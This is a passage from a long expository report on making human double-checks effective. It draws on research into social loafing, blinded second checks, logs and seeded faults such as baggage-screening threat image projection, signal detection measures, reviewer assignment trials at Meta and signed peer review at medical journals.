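Participants expected to learn their scores, but nothing in the experiment's description suggests that they would lose money or a job over a bad one. An organisation might therefore get much of the benefit from feedback without attaching rewards or punishments to it. Participants also knew that the researchers would see their scores, so the experiments don't show whether the effect came from wanting to meet their own standards, wanting to look competent to the researchers, or both.

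A promise of feedback might work less well on people who have heard it before. Participants came for a single session and expected feedback at the end, so they couldn't find out whether anyone took an interest in the scores. A control-room operator who has worked a hundred shifts knows whether low scores lead to a conversation with the supervisor or are only recorded. If nothing ever happens, operators could gradually stop expecting to be evaluated. Regular feedback could also become more effective over time, by teaching checkers which kinds of fault they tend to miss. A one-session experiment can't test either possibility.

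The laboratory setting could bias the results in either direction. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* quotes Cymek on the need for tests with skilled workers in real workplaces, and reports the researchers' concern that people in a laboratory know they are being watched. That should make them more careful, so loafing is probably worse in long routine shifts with little monitoring. But students have no stake in an imaginary chemical plant, so they may loaf more than operators who could be hurt by a real one. It would be unwise to expect exactly a 25% loss, or a complete recovery, in any particular workplace.

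The scores would also be hard to produce in a workplace, because nobody has programmed its failures in advance. A workplace can instead use seeded faults, which are known faults placed among real items, and measure how many a checker finds. Counting clicks, as the researchers' software did, is easier but less reliable, because people who expect to be scored on opening readings can open them without thinking about them. In a later experiment, people who inspected circuit boards with a robot partner uncovered almost all of each board, but they found fewer of the defects the robot had missed than people working alone did.

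### When the second checker sees the first verdict

The operators in the simulated plant worked at the same time, but in workplaces the second check often comes after the first, and the second person receives the item with a signature or a completed form attached. Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied this arrangement by having two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) recounts that people in second position who saw that their partner made almost no errors checked less and less often. They then missed more of the defects their partner had overlooked than people who did the whole check alone did.

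Cymek and Manzey had expected people to make less effort when they could see how good a partner's work was, because they could also see how little their own check added. In the earlier batch of 1,000 invoices, 10 are false. The first accountant flags eight of them and passes everything else. A second accountant who sees those verdicts has 992 passed invoices to examine, of which two are false, or about one in 500. After reading 200 of them and finding nothing wrong, the second accountant could naturally conclude that the first is very good and that the rest need only a glance. A blinded accountant gets all 1,000 invoices, of which one in 100 is false, and so is reminded more often that false invoices exist.

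In both cases, the second accountant can add only the two invoices that the first one missed. Blinding keeps the second accountant from finding out, item by item, how seldom the second check is needed, although it does not make that check any more necessary. Blinding also prevents copying. An accountant who has seen "approved" on a form may read the invoice looking for reasons to agree, and then miss a fault for the same reason the first accountant did.

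How hard the second checker works depends a lot on what they believe about the first. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) describes a 2011 study by Marold in which participants monitored an automated system with a supposed partner. Participants who were told that the partner was motivated to do well checked less than people working alone, while those told that the partner might be loafing worked harder to make up for it. This extra effort is called social compensation, and it tends to occur when people care about the result and expect little of their partner.

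Bertović tested the same idea on people who knew something about inspection, mostly trainees in non-destructive testing but also some trainers and researchers. Inspectors in this field look for defects in a part without damaging it, for instance by sending ultrasound through the metal. The participants examined 20 ultrasound images from a copper canister of the kind intended for spent nuclear fuel, and had to find and measure 37 signals of possible defects.

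In one experiment, 29 men did an inspection task twice, once believing that they were working alone and once believing that a colleague would repeat the inspection after them. They did equally well both times, even though their results were anonymous. This may mean that people who care about their trade don't relax just because somebody will check their work. But the men missed only about one of the 37 signals on average, so a difference in detection had little room to appear. Measuring the signals was harder, but the difference between five errors and six was not significant there either.

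In the other experiment, 55 participants checked a report that a previous inspector had supposedly written. Bertović had put 13 errors in it: three missing signals, eight wrong measurements and two false alarms. Some participants heard that the inspector had years of experience, which Bertović expected would make them less careful, but it made no difference. The participants could see the inspector's mistakes, and most thought their own work was better. On average they found more signals than the report contained and removed false alarms, but they ended up with as many measurement errors as the report had.

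Bertović interprets this as compensation for a weak partner. The evidence for that is thin, because anyone who checks a faulty report at all will probably improve on it. To show that the participants made an extra effort, the experiment would have needed a comparison group who inspected the same images alone. The experiment does suggest that seeing the first checker's verdict need not make the second checker complacent if the verdict is clearly wrong. But in an organisation with competent first checkers, the second checkers will mostly see correct verdicts, so the second checkers are likely to learn what Cymek and Manzey's participants learned.

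Blinding alone may also be too little, because people can rely on a partner's check without seeing its result. In the 2016 control-room study, partners could not see each other's screens and never heard what the other had found, yet they checked a quarter less than people working alone. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling each operator that a catch by the partner would count for both. The operators also had two other jobs competing for their attention, which may have contributed.

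### Blinding outside the laboratory

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it to a patient. The systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse influenced the second, for example by reading out the dose. Those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. A hospital that audits only whether both nurses signed would rate compliance as excellent.

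The review recommends making the check independent by having the second nurse compare the prepared drug directly with the original order and look at the first nurse's check only afterwards. This is sensible, but only one in a hundred of the observed checks was fully independent, which is too few to say much about how many errors such checks prevent.

*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods directly. In the simulation, 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to identify trains that were on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Interruptions made no measurable difference. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it. The experiment didn't compare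 either method with one person working alone.

Independence is hard to maintain even where a rule requires it. Bertović cites a German nuclear safety standard under which the plant owner and an authorised inspector must carry out certain manual ultrasound tests independently. In practice, two inspectors examine the part without seeing each other's results, then discuss their findings until they agree closely enough. This design is good because each inspector forms a judgment alone and the pair can still use what both have noticed. However, the inspectors often know each other, and both have usually seen the results of the previous inspection. Practitioners in other industries told Bertović that a second inspection of the whole area is rare. Usually a supervisor checks the work only if the first inspector has found a defect, and often does so just by reading the report.

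A supervisor who checks only reported defects can catch false alarms but not defects the inspector missed, however much effort the supervisor makes. Before an organisation tries to motivate its second checkers, it should make sure they receive the items themselves, including those the first checker passed.

### Why individual scores work better with blinding

Accountability can help even when people check in sequence. In Bertović's account of Conte and Jacobs's *Redundant systems influences on performance*, students did a routine check for 12 errors planted in transcripts, either alone or in a chain where another student, a faculty member or a computer checked before or after them. They made more errors in a chain than alone, and even more when they thought the backup was reliable. Their effort dropped less when their individual work was identifiable.

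But an individual score is easier to fake when the second accountant can see the first one's verdicts. In the example with 1,000 invoices, a second accountant who copies every verdict judges 998 of them correctly without reading any, and so receives a score of 99.8%. The office could detect the copying only from the two false invoices that the first accountant passed, and two are far too few to tell a careful person from a careless one.

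If the second accountant works blind, the office can score both people on all 10 false invoices, provided it eventually learns which ones they were. That is still a small number, but it is five times as many, and the second accountant can't get any right by copying. Someone who passes everything unread will miss all 10, whereas without blinding they would appear to have caught eight.

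## What a log of individual judgments can and cannot show

If two accountants check the same invoices without seeing each other's verdicts, their office can score each of them only if it records what each decided. A signature on the payment form is not enough. A fuller log would have seven entries for every check. The table lists what each entry can show and how a checker could game it.

| Entry | What it can reveal | How a checker could game it |
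|---|---|---|
| Item | Which kinds of item the checker gets wrong | Picking the easy items |
| Checker | Whose judgment it was | Working under a colleague's login |
| Verdict, entered before seeing anyone else's | A judgment the office can compare with a partner's | Agreeing on the answer aloud beforehand |
| Evidence opened | Documents the checker never looked at | Opening everything and reading nothing |
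| Time spent | Checks too short to be real | Leaving the item open on the screen |
| Confidence | Doubts behind a pass | Marking every verdict "unsure" |
| Later truth, where known | Whether the verdict was right | Flagging anything doubtful, if only misses count |

The office should lock each verdict as soon as the checker enters it. If the two accountants then compare notes and one changes their mind, that accountant can add the new verdict beside the old one, correcting the mistake without erasing it. Assigning items at random also helps, because otherwise an accountant who gets all the handwritten foreign invoices will look worse than a colleague who gets the phone bills.

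### Why time and clicks are weak evidence

Viewing time is the easiest entry to collect. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) explain in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* that Meta tracks how long its engineers look at each proposed code change. They also mention a commercial tool that has recorded viewing time since 2006 to identify "rubberstamping", meaning that a reviewer looked too briefly for the size of the change. Viewing time can expose neglect, since a reviewer who approves 900 lines after four seconds almost certainly didn't read them. But it can't establish that anyone paid attention, because a reviewer who had the page open for forty minutes may have been at lunch.

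Even when people do spend longer on an item, they may not catch more errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets in images. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not increase detection, and neither did having two people search together. If an office required at least a minute per invoice, its log would show times of a minute or more, but checkers might not catch any more false invoices.

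A record of which evidence people opened has a similar weakness, because they can look at a fault without recognising it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students who searched for a rare letter among 24 similar shapes. Under ordinary conditions the students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at about 18% of the targets, and they looked at another 14% without identifying them. A log of opened documents could at best reveal the misses in which the checker never looked at the fault.

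The office can ask checkers to record something they would know only from reading the item. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article by the safety consultancy Human Reliability, recommends having the checker write down the pressure on a gauge instead of initialling a box. An accountant could likewise copy the last four digits of the supplier's bank account from the original contract. That would show the accountant opened the contract, unless the digits were already on a colleague's form. The article also describes what hospital nurses called a "goldfish check", in which one nurse holds up a bag of clear fluid from a distance and the other can confirm only that there are no goldfish in it. If the chart has only initials, nobody reading it can tell a goldfish check from a careful one.

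### Seeded faults in baggage screening

The most valuable entry in the log is whether each item turned out to be faulty, and it is also the hardest to fill in. Suppose an accountant catches 80 of the 100 false invoices in a batch of 10,000. The other 20 are among the more than 8,000 invoices the accountant passed, so an audit of 1,000 of those at random will find only about two. Seeded faults avoid this problem because the office already knows which items are faulty.

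The best-known example is threat image projection (TIP), which many airports use to test the security officers who read X-ray images of baggage. The software occasionally adds a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied four years of these tests at a European airport, covering 1.2 million projected threats and 728 officers.

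Officers at this airport logged in with a personal ID, and the software added a projected threat to 2.9% of bags. An officer who suspected something pressed a button and learned at once whether the threat was projected. If it was, the officer examined the bag again without it. If not, staff inspected the bag itself. The system recorded a hit or a miss for every projected threat. An accounts office that seeded false invoices would similarly need to withdraw them before anyone paid them.

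The TIP scores did reflect how well officers caught real items. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and officers caught 79% of them. An officer whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item. But officers caught a larger share of projected threats than of real items, so someone who scores 90% on TIP probably catches less than 90% of real threats.

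Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted TIP, compared with airports that had not. Officers may have tried harder because they knew somebody was scoring them. But TIP also makes threats seem more common, and people are better at finding things they expect to find, so the higher detection rates may not mean that officers became more careful.

Becker and colleagues tested this second explanation with students who searched for a letter that appeared on 10% of screens. Adding 50 seeded screens, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the unseeded targets without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment, even students who received no feedback on the seeded screens got better at finding the letter that was seeded most often. Feedback seemed to help, but it wasn't essential. So if detection improves after an organisation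 starts seeding faults, individual accountability may explain little of the improvement.

The benefit was also limited to the kind of target that was seeded. When students searched for two different letters and only one ever appeared on the seeded screens, they got no better at finding the other. Real faults are less distinct from one another than letters are, so seeding one kind might help people find related kinds more than this result suggests. Still, an office that seeds only duplicate invoices could make its accountants better at spotting duplicates but not invented suppliers.

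Checkers can also learn to recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked officers to rate a sample of TIP images, and 24% had visible flaws. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, and in others the threat lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, then measured how much these flaws helped officers find threats. They showed 600 of the images to 83 officers from a large airport. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but impossible positions did not, perhaps because an officer notices those only after seeing the threat. The researchers estimated that without the odd angles the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7%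 to 12.8%. Easy, sparsely filled bags distorted the scores far more. Leaving them out lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points, and a real attacker would be unlikely to choose such a bag.

Officers may also remember particular images. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Its two image libraries each held about 250 different threats, seen from four angles, and an average officer was shown about 690 projected threats a year. Each threat would therefore have appeared between one and three times a year, perhaps often enough for an officer to remember the more distinctive ones.

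Officers who only ever encounter projected threats may come to treat the whole job as a test. Buser and colleagues warn that such officers may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat, and they recommend continuing to send real objects through as well. Seeding can also worsen relations with staff. Bassetti (2017), in *Airport security contradictions*, studied an Italian airport where a change to the TIP system had unplanned side effects, and found that such effects can increase workers' resistance.

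### How many faults a fair score needs

Suppose one accountant catches 80% of false invoices and another catches 60%. How many false invoices must each of them see before the office can tell them apart? The usual convention allows a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These two requirements correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on a bell curve, and the number of faults each person needs is

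n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 80.

If 1% of invoices are false, each accountant must check about 8,000 to see 80 false ones. At 50 invoices a day that takes 160 working days, and the office must eventually discover all 80. Seeding faults at the airport's rate of 2.9% would cut the number to about 2,800 invoices. Smaller differences take more checking. Telling a catch rate of 80% from one of 70% takes about 290 faults per accountant, or 29,000 invoices at the 1% rate.

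Gross neglect shows up much sooner, since about a dozen faults each are enough to tell an accountant who catches 80% from one who catches 20%. A log is therefore more useful for identifying someone who barely looks than for ranking people who all do a reasonable job. Even a score based on 80 faults is rough, because an accountant who catches 64 of them could have a true catch rate from about 70% to 87%. And if a manager tests 40 equally good accountants against the same standard, about two will appear to differ from it by chance.

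Buser and colleagues got similar numbers from the airport records using a different method. They calculated the reliability of the scores, the share of the variation between officers that comes from real differences rather than luck. On average, an officer needed 125 projected threats for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. They consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining.

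Reliability fell as the officers' scores improved. By the last six months, most hit rates were so high that they differed little between officers, and a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 projected threats, more than any officer had seen. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

### Finding more faults or only flagging more

A checker can raise their hit rate by flagging more items, without looking any harder. For example, someone who flags everything catches every fault. To tell whether a checker is looking harder or just flagging more readily, the office also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that the checker flags.

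Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each item gives the checker some impression of how suspicious it is, that faulty items seem more suspicious on average, and that the checker flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions from faulty and sound items, so it measures how well the checker tells them apart. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence the checker needs before flagging, and a lower value means more flags. The formulas are

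d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

where z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28. A checker with 70% hits and 10% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.81 before rounding.

In this example, the checker reviews 10,000 invoices, 100 of which are false. The table shows the checker's results before the office introduces individual scores, and two ways the hit rate might rise to 85% afterwards.

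| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False invoices found | Sound invoices flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before scoring | 70% | 10% | 70 | 990 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| After: more cautious | 85% | 22% | 85 | 2,178 | 1.81 | −0.13 |
| After: more vigilant | 85% | 10% | 85 | 990 | 2.32 | 0.12 |

In both cases the accountant finds 15 more false invoices, so an office that counts only hits would see no difference. But the cautious accountant is no better at telling false invoices from sound ones, and raises 1,188 more false alarms, or about 79 for each additional false invoice found. That may still be worthwhile if a false invoice is very expensive, but it does not show that the accountant is reading more carefully, because fear of blame could produce the same figures. The vigilant accountant also finds 15 more, but raises no more false alarms than before. The value of c falls here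 too, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two averages and that midpoint has moved. The change in d′ is therefore the better guide for telling the two cases apart.

TIP records usually don't allow this calculation. The system that Buser and colleagues studied gave only a total count of the flagged bags that had no projected threat, and officers had flagged many of those bags for good reasons, such as an oversized bottle of liquid. An officer using such a system could improve their score by flagging a bag whenever in doubt and leaving the extra searches to colleagues.

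Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found something close to the cautious pattern when they used seeded faults in place of a second reader. They had students search simulated breast scans for tumours. In one condition, two people read each scan independently. In the other, one person read each scan and spent the time saved on extra scans that always contained a tumour. In both conditions, other students reviewed some of the readers' decisions. In the more realistic of the two experiments, the single-reader condition produced more hits than the two-reader condition, but false alarms almost tripled to about 20%, and d′ was about the same.

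This appears to conflict with Becker's result, in which seeding raised hits but not false alarms. Task difficulty may explain the difference. Becker's students hardly ever mistook another shape for the target, so they could improve by searching better. Chen and Howe's students often couldn't tell a tumour from the background, and expecting more tumours made them see more. Many workplace checks also involve faults that are hard to distinguish, so an office that seeds faults in them should monitor false alarms.

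Rarity affects the criterion even when nobody seeds anything. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 publications that compared searches for rare and common targets. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that nothing was there, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Someone who misses rare faults may therefore be as able to recognise them as before, but need stronger evidence before reporting one.

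Feedback after every item was associated with a larger shift towards passing. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The studies compared also differed in other ways, but the result is a reason not to tell accountants after each ordinary invoice that they were right to pass it. An office could give immediate feedback on seeded faults and save the rest for a periodic summary. The meta-analysis found no such shift with summaries, though the evidence on them came from a single publication.

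The formula for d′ also rests on the assumption that impressions of faulty items vary no more than impressions of sound ones. That assumption can fail because some faults are glaring and others nearly invisible. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) instructed 31 airport officers to flag more freely. The officers' d′ fell, although their ability presumably had not. An alternative measure, d_a, which allows for the extra variety among faults, stayed constant.

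Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a alongside d′, on the assumption that impressions of faulty items vary twice as much as impressions of sound ones. On d_a, the cautious accountant in the table improved from 1.47 to 1.80. If the accountant had only lowered their threshold until they flagged 22% of sound invoices, they would have caught about 78% of faulty ones, not 85%.

Confidence ratings can help settle which assumption fits a particular job. The office can calculate an accountant's hit and false-alarm rates counting only the invoices they were certain about as flagged, then add the ones they were fairly sure about, and so on. Plotted together, these pairs of rates form a curve that shows how the accountant's hits and false alarms rise together. If a later pair falls on the same curve, the accountant has become more or less cautious. If it lies above the curve, they have become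 better at telling faulty invoices from correct ones. This method fails if accountants mark everything "unsure" to protect themselves, so the office should not penalise confident mistakes more than doubtful ones.

### Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening is one of the few fields that keep something like the full log for individual checkers. *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* (2017) describes the quarterly reports that BreastScreen Australia gives each radiologist. The reports list how many scans the radiologist read, how often they recalled a woman for further tests, how many cancers they found and how many they missed. Radiologists in the study said they valued the feedback, but interviews can't show whether it helped them find more cancers.

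The most direct comparison is *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (2008), which studied 21 radiologists, some of whom received feedback on their work. Those who did were better at recognizing that healthy women did not have cancer (odds ratio 1.37) but no better at detecting cancer (0.98). The second figure is very uncertain because the study had so few radiologists (confidence interval 0.43 to 2.27). Feedback was also not assigned at random, so the radiologists who received it may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if radiologists, like the accountants, hear mostly about their needless flags.

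*Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* (2021) reports a more favourable result from test scans with known answers. Radiologists in Vietnam detected more cancers after working through a training set with immediate feedback. This suggests that they learned what to look for, which is useful but different from paying closer attention late in a long week of scans.

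Scores on test scans also vary with the setting. *Radiologist Self-training* (2022) reports results for radiologists who read Australian test sets at their own clinics or at workshops. Among those who did not work for BreastScreen Australia, clinic readers correctly cleared 79% of healthy cases and workshop readers 73%, although both groups found about the same share of cancers. An organisation that compares individuals should therefore test them under the same conditions.

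None of this evidence comes from an experiment that scored some radiologists' everyday readings and left others unscored. An organisation with several similar teams could run such an experiment by seeding the same faults in every team's work, so that faults seemed equally common to everyone, but telling only half the teams that it would score their members individually. If d′ then rose more in those teams than in the others, the scoring would be the likely reason.

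## Named owners: assigned reviewers, signed reviews and named auditors

Naming the person who does a check takes much less work than keeping a full log, and an organisation can do it in three ways. It can assign an invoice to one accountant so the whole office knows whose job it is, show the accountant's name to the supplier who sent the invoice, or publish the name. Assigning the invoice changes who does the work, while showing or publishing the name changes only who can praise or criticise the accountant.

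In trials, assigning a reviewer got checks done sooner. Showing reviewers' names to the people whose work they reviewed made little difference to the quality of the reviews, probably because the editors already knew the names.

### Giving the review to one person

At Meta, every proposed code change needs one reviewer's acceptance before it can go ahead. The author can ask particular people or a whole team to review it. Asking a team is convenient when the author doesn't know which member to choose, but Rigby and colleagues suspected that each member would think "someone else will probably review this".

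An experiment in the spring of 2023 tested a remedy on 12,500 authors, half of whom carried on as before. When an author in the other half requested a review only from a team, software randomly picked one of the three most highly recommended reviewers and assigned the review to that person. Time in review fell by 11.6%. This measure includes the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer or under review, but not the time the author spends reworking it.

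There was no sign that reviewers achieved this by rushing. Viewing time, which Meta tracks to guard against rubber-stamping, did not change significantly (p = 0.37). One developer worried that the assigned reviews would take time away from other reviews, so the researchers also looked at changes that already had a named reviewer and found no significant slowdown.

The trial is good evidence about speed, but nobody counted the faults that reviewers caught. Viewing time doesn't suggest that assigned reviewers read more carefully, so the main change was probably that somebody started sooner. Meta got a smaller improvement from reminders alone. Average time in review fell by 7% when a program sent chat messages to the most likely reviewers of changes that had waited too long. Part of the benefit of naming an owner may be that a request reaches someone who knows it is meant for them.

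The software also looked for suitable people, so the trial combined naming a reviewer with finding a good one. Its strongest predictor was how long a candidate had spent looking at the same author's earlier changes. In another of Rigby's experiments, with 28,000 authors, the software moved less busy reviewers up the list of recommendations. Authors then picked the first name for 20% of changes, down from 30%. They seem to have skipped people who had time but lacked the expertise. A manager who assigns checks to whoever is free can't rely on authors to correct the choice, and will sometimes name someone who can't do the job.

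Meta's problem also differed from that of two accountants who must both approve an invoice. A request sent to a team can sit untouched because everybody is waiting for a volunteer, and naming one person ends the wait. The two accountants both have to act, and the risk is that neither looks closely. The trial doesn't show whether a named owner would help with that.

### An extra reviewer for risky changes

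A later trial at Meta came closer to a multi-reviewer check because it added a named reviewer to changes that were going through ordinary review anyway. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week experiment on 15,794 changes that a language model had rated among the 5% most likely to cause an incident after release.

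Half the changes followed the usual process. For the other half, the software assigned an additional reviewer. If the author tried to release the change without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer, the software showed a warning and prompted the author for a reason. The author could give one and go ahead, but the system recorded it. The author could also resolve the warning by making the change easy to switch off if something went wrong.

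With the new process, the share of risky changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56% in relative terms, for example from 20 in every 100 to about 22. Authors also abandoned 13% more changes and published 5% more revised versions, while reviewers wrote 6% more comments. The time from submission to release grew by only 0.45%, and the time reviewers spent looking at the code grew by 0.97%.

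The results are encouraging for the whole package, but it's hard to know how much the named reviewer contributed. Authors in the new process had an extra reviewer and had to justify going ahead without approval. Some may have improved their code just to avoid writing the justification, in which case the trial is better evidence about making authors answerable than about making reviewers answerable. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have reacted to the risk warning itself.

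The main outcome is also a prediction, and nobody has shown that the lower scores led to fewer incidents. The model uses information about a change as well as the code, so an author might lower the score by describing the change more clearly or adding a better test plan, which could be useful but wouldn't remove a fault.

A second trial varied only how the software chose the extra reviewer. It covered 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%. The new method favoured people who had recently worked with the author and commented on the relevant files. Reviewers chosen this way wrote 9.94% more comments and accepted 7.77% more changes than those chosen by the old method, but the share of changes that ended below the risk threshold did not differ significantly (p = 0.59).

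When the process assigned an unsuitable reviewer, the author or the reviewer could hand the review to somebody else, giving a reason such as that the first person was away or didn't know the code. The change still had a named reviewer, and the reasons helped the company choose reviewers better. An accounts office could do the same, provided the first accountant remains responsible until the second accepts the work.

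### Showing the name to the person under review

Meta's programmers can see who reviews their code, but scientific journals traditionally hide reviewers' names, although the reviewers usually know who wrote the papers. Supporters of signed review expect reviewers to take more care when their names are on their reports, while opponents expect them to soften their criticism, particularly when a junior researcher reviews a powerful researcher's work.

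Medical journals have tested signed review in randomised trials. Fiona Godlee, an editor who favours signed review, summarised the early trials in her commentary *Making Reviewers Visible* (2002). In one 1998 trial, she and two colleagues put eight errors into a paper that 221 reviewers then read. Reviewers who had to sign found no more of the errors than those who stayed anonymous. The average reviewer commented on only about two of the eight.

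This trial is especially useful because it used seeded faults and so measured detection directly. If two reviewers each catch a quarter of the errors independently, together they catch 44%. Signing evidently did not raise that figure. Either the reviewers were already trying as hard as they were willing to, or they lacked the statistical knowledge to recognise the errors, which signing could not give them.

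In the other trials, editors rated the quality of the reviews from 1 to 5 on such things as whether the reviewer had discussed the paper's methods and backed up criticisms with examples. In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) sent each of 125 papers submitted to the *BMJ* to two reviewers. They asked one to agree to be identified to the author and let the other remain anonymous. The editors scored the reviews without knowing which reviewer had been asked to be identified.

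A trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* in 2000 used a similar scale. In the last trial in the table, all reviewers signed their reports to the author, and half also learned that the *BMJ* might post the signed report on its website.

| Trial | Who would see the name | Quality, more open v less open | Time per review | Refusals to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, 1998 | The author | No significant difference in errors found | No data | No significant difference |
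| *BMJ*, 1999 | The author | 3.09 v 3.06 | No significant difference | 35% v 23% |
| *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2000 | The author | 3.35 v 3.14 | 2.05 v 1.65 hours | No comparison |
| *BMJ*, 2010 | The author, and possibly the public | No significant difference (0.04 points) | 182 v 157 minutes | No comparison |

Before the 1999 trial began, the *BMJ* team decided that a difference of 0.4 points would matter to an editor. The confidence interval put any benefit from signing below 0.2, so the trial is unlikely to have missed a benefit that large. The psychiatry journal did find a statistically significant improvement, but it was 0.21 points, about half of what the *BMJ* team considered important. The scale measures what a review covers and how constructive it is, but not whether the reviewer's criticisms are correct.

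Signing had clearer effects on reviewers' courtesy and recommendations. At the psychiatry journal, signed reviews scored 4.51 out of 5 for courtesy, compared with 4.27 for unsigned ones. Reviewers who signed recommended rejecting 18% of papers, compared with 33% for anonymous reviewers. In signal detection terms, those who signed may have needed more evidence before recommending rejection. Nobody knew how many of the papers deserved rejection, so it is unclear whether this made their recommendations better or worse. The 1999 trial found a smaller, statistically non-significant difference in the same direction.

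Signed review can also make reviewers harder to recruit. At the refusal rates in the 1999 trial, an editor who needs 100 signed reviews must invite about 154 people, compared with 130 for anonymous reviews. Nine of the 44 people who refused in the signed group gave opposition to open review as their main reason. But the reviewers lost may have been weaker than those who agreed to sign. Before its trial, the psychiatry journal asked 322 reviewers whether they would sign, and 76% agreed. Those who refused continued to review anonymously, and their reviews scored an average of 2.78, lower than the average for either group in the trial.

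Employees can't turn down work as freely as unpaid reviewers can. An accountant who dislikes being named to suppliers may have to check the invoice anyway. The accountant might then avoid being named in other ways, such as passing difficult invoices to a colleague.

### Why signing made so little difference

Signed review resembles the remedy that worked in the early loafing experiments, but the unsigned reviewers in these trials were anonymous only to the author. The editor had chosen them, knew their names, read their reports and could decide never to invite them again, so both groups were identifiable to the person best placed to evaluate them. The trials therefore measured the effect of identifying reviewers to the author as well as the editor.

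Authors are also poor judges of reviews. When van Rooyen and colleagues asked authors to rate their reviews before learning whether their papers had been accepted, the authors gave an average of 3.20 to reviews that recommended publication and 2.65 to those that recommended rejection. Editors rated the two kinds about equally, at 3.14 and 3.04. A reviewer who wants the author's good opinion can get it more easily by recommending publication than by finding an error. Showing an accountant's name to the supplier would create the same incentive to approve, because the supplier wants to be paid.

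Naming reviewers to each other may improve reviews more than naming them to the author. In an earlier *BMJ* trial, reviewers whose names were given to the paper's other reviewer, but not to the author, wrote slightly better reviews than those whose names were withheld from both. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter to an editor. A co-reviewer has read the same paper and can notice what the other missed, whereas an author may not want to.

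Signing looks more beneficial in studies where reviewers choose whether to sign. *Making Reviewers Visible* describes one from 1990 in which 43% of reviewers chose to sign, and editors found their reviews more courteous and constructive. But reviewers may be more willing to sign reviews they are proud of, so good work could lead to signing. The same problem affects a finding in the review *The academic impact of Open Science*, that signed reports were on average 15% longer at journals where signing was optional. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* found reports about 5% better at a journal with open review than at one with anonymous review. This is also weak evidence, because the two journals covered different subjects and used different reviewers.

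### Publishing reviewers' names

Signing a review might have a stronger effect if strangers could read it, not just the author. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted*, tested this with 471 reviewers, who learned which group they were in only after agreeing to take part. Those who knew that the journal might post their signed report spent 25 minutes (about 16%) longer on it, but neither editors nor authors rated the reports significantly better.

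Reviewers may have spent the extra minutes on wording their reports. If the prospect of having their reports posted had made them examine the papers more closely, one would expect the largest increase for papers they recommended accepting, because the journal posted reports only on papers it published. The increase for those papers was 22 minutes and was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence because the confidence interval was wide, but it is consistent with other checking tasks in which people spent longer on an item without finding more.

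Of the 1,039 people the journal approached for this trial, 55% declined. Everybody received the same invitation, so there is no comparison group to show whether that rate is unusually high. Because of the refusals, the trial tested only people who were willing to have their names on the internet. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that such people may have been careful already, and that publicity might have a larger effect on reviewers in general.

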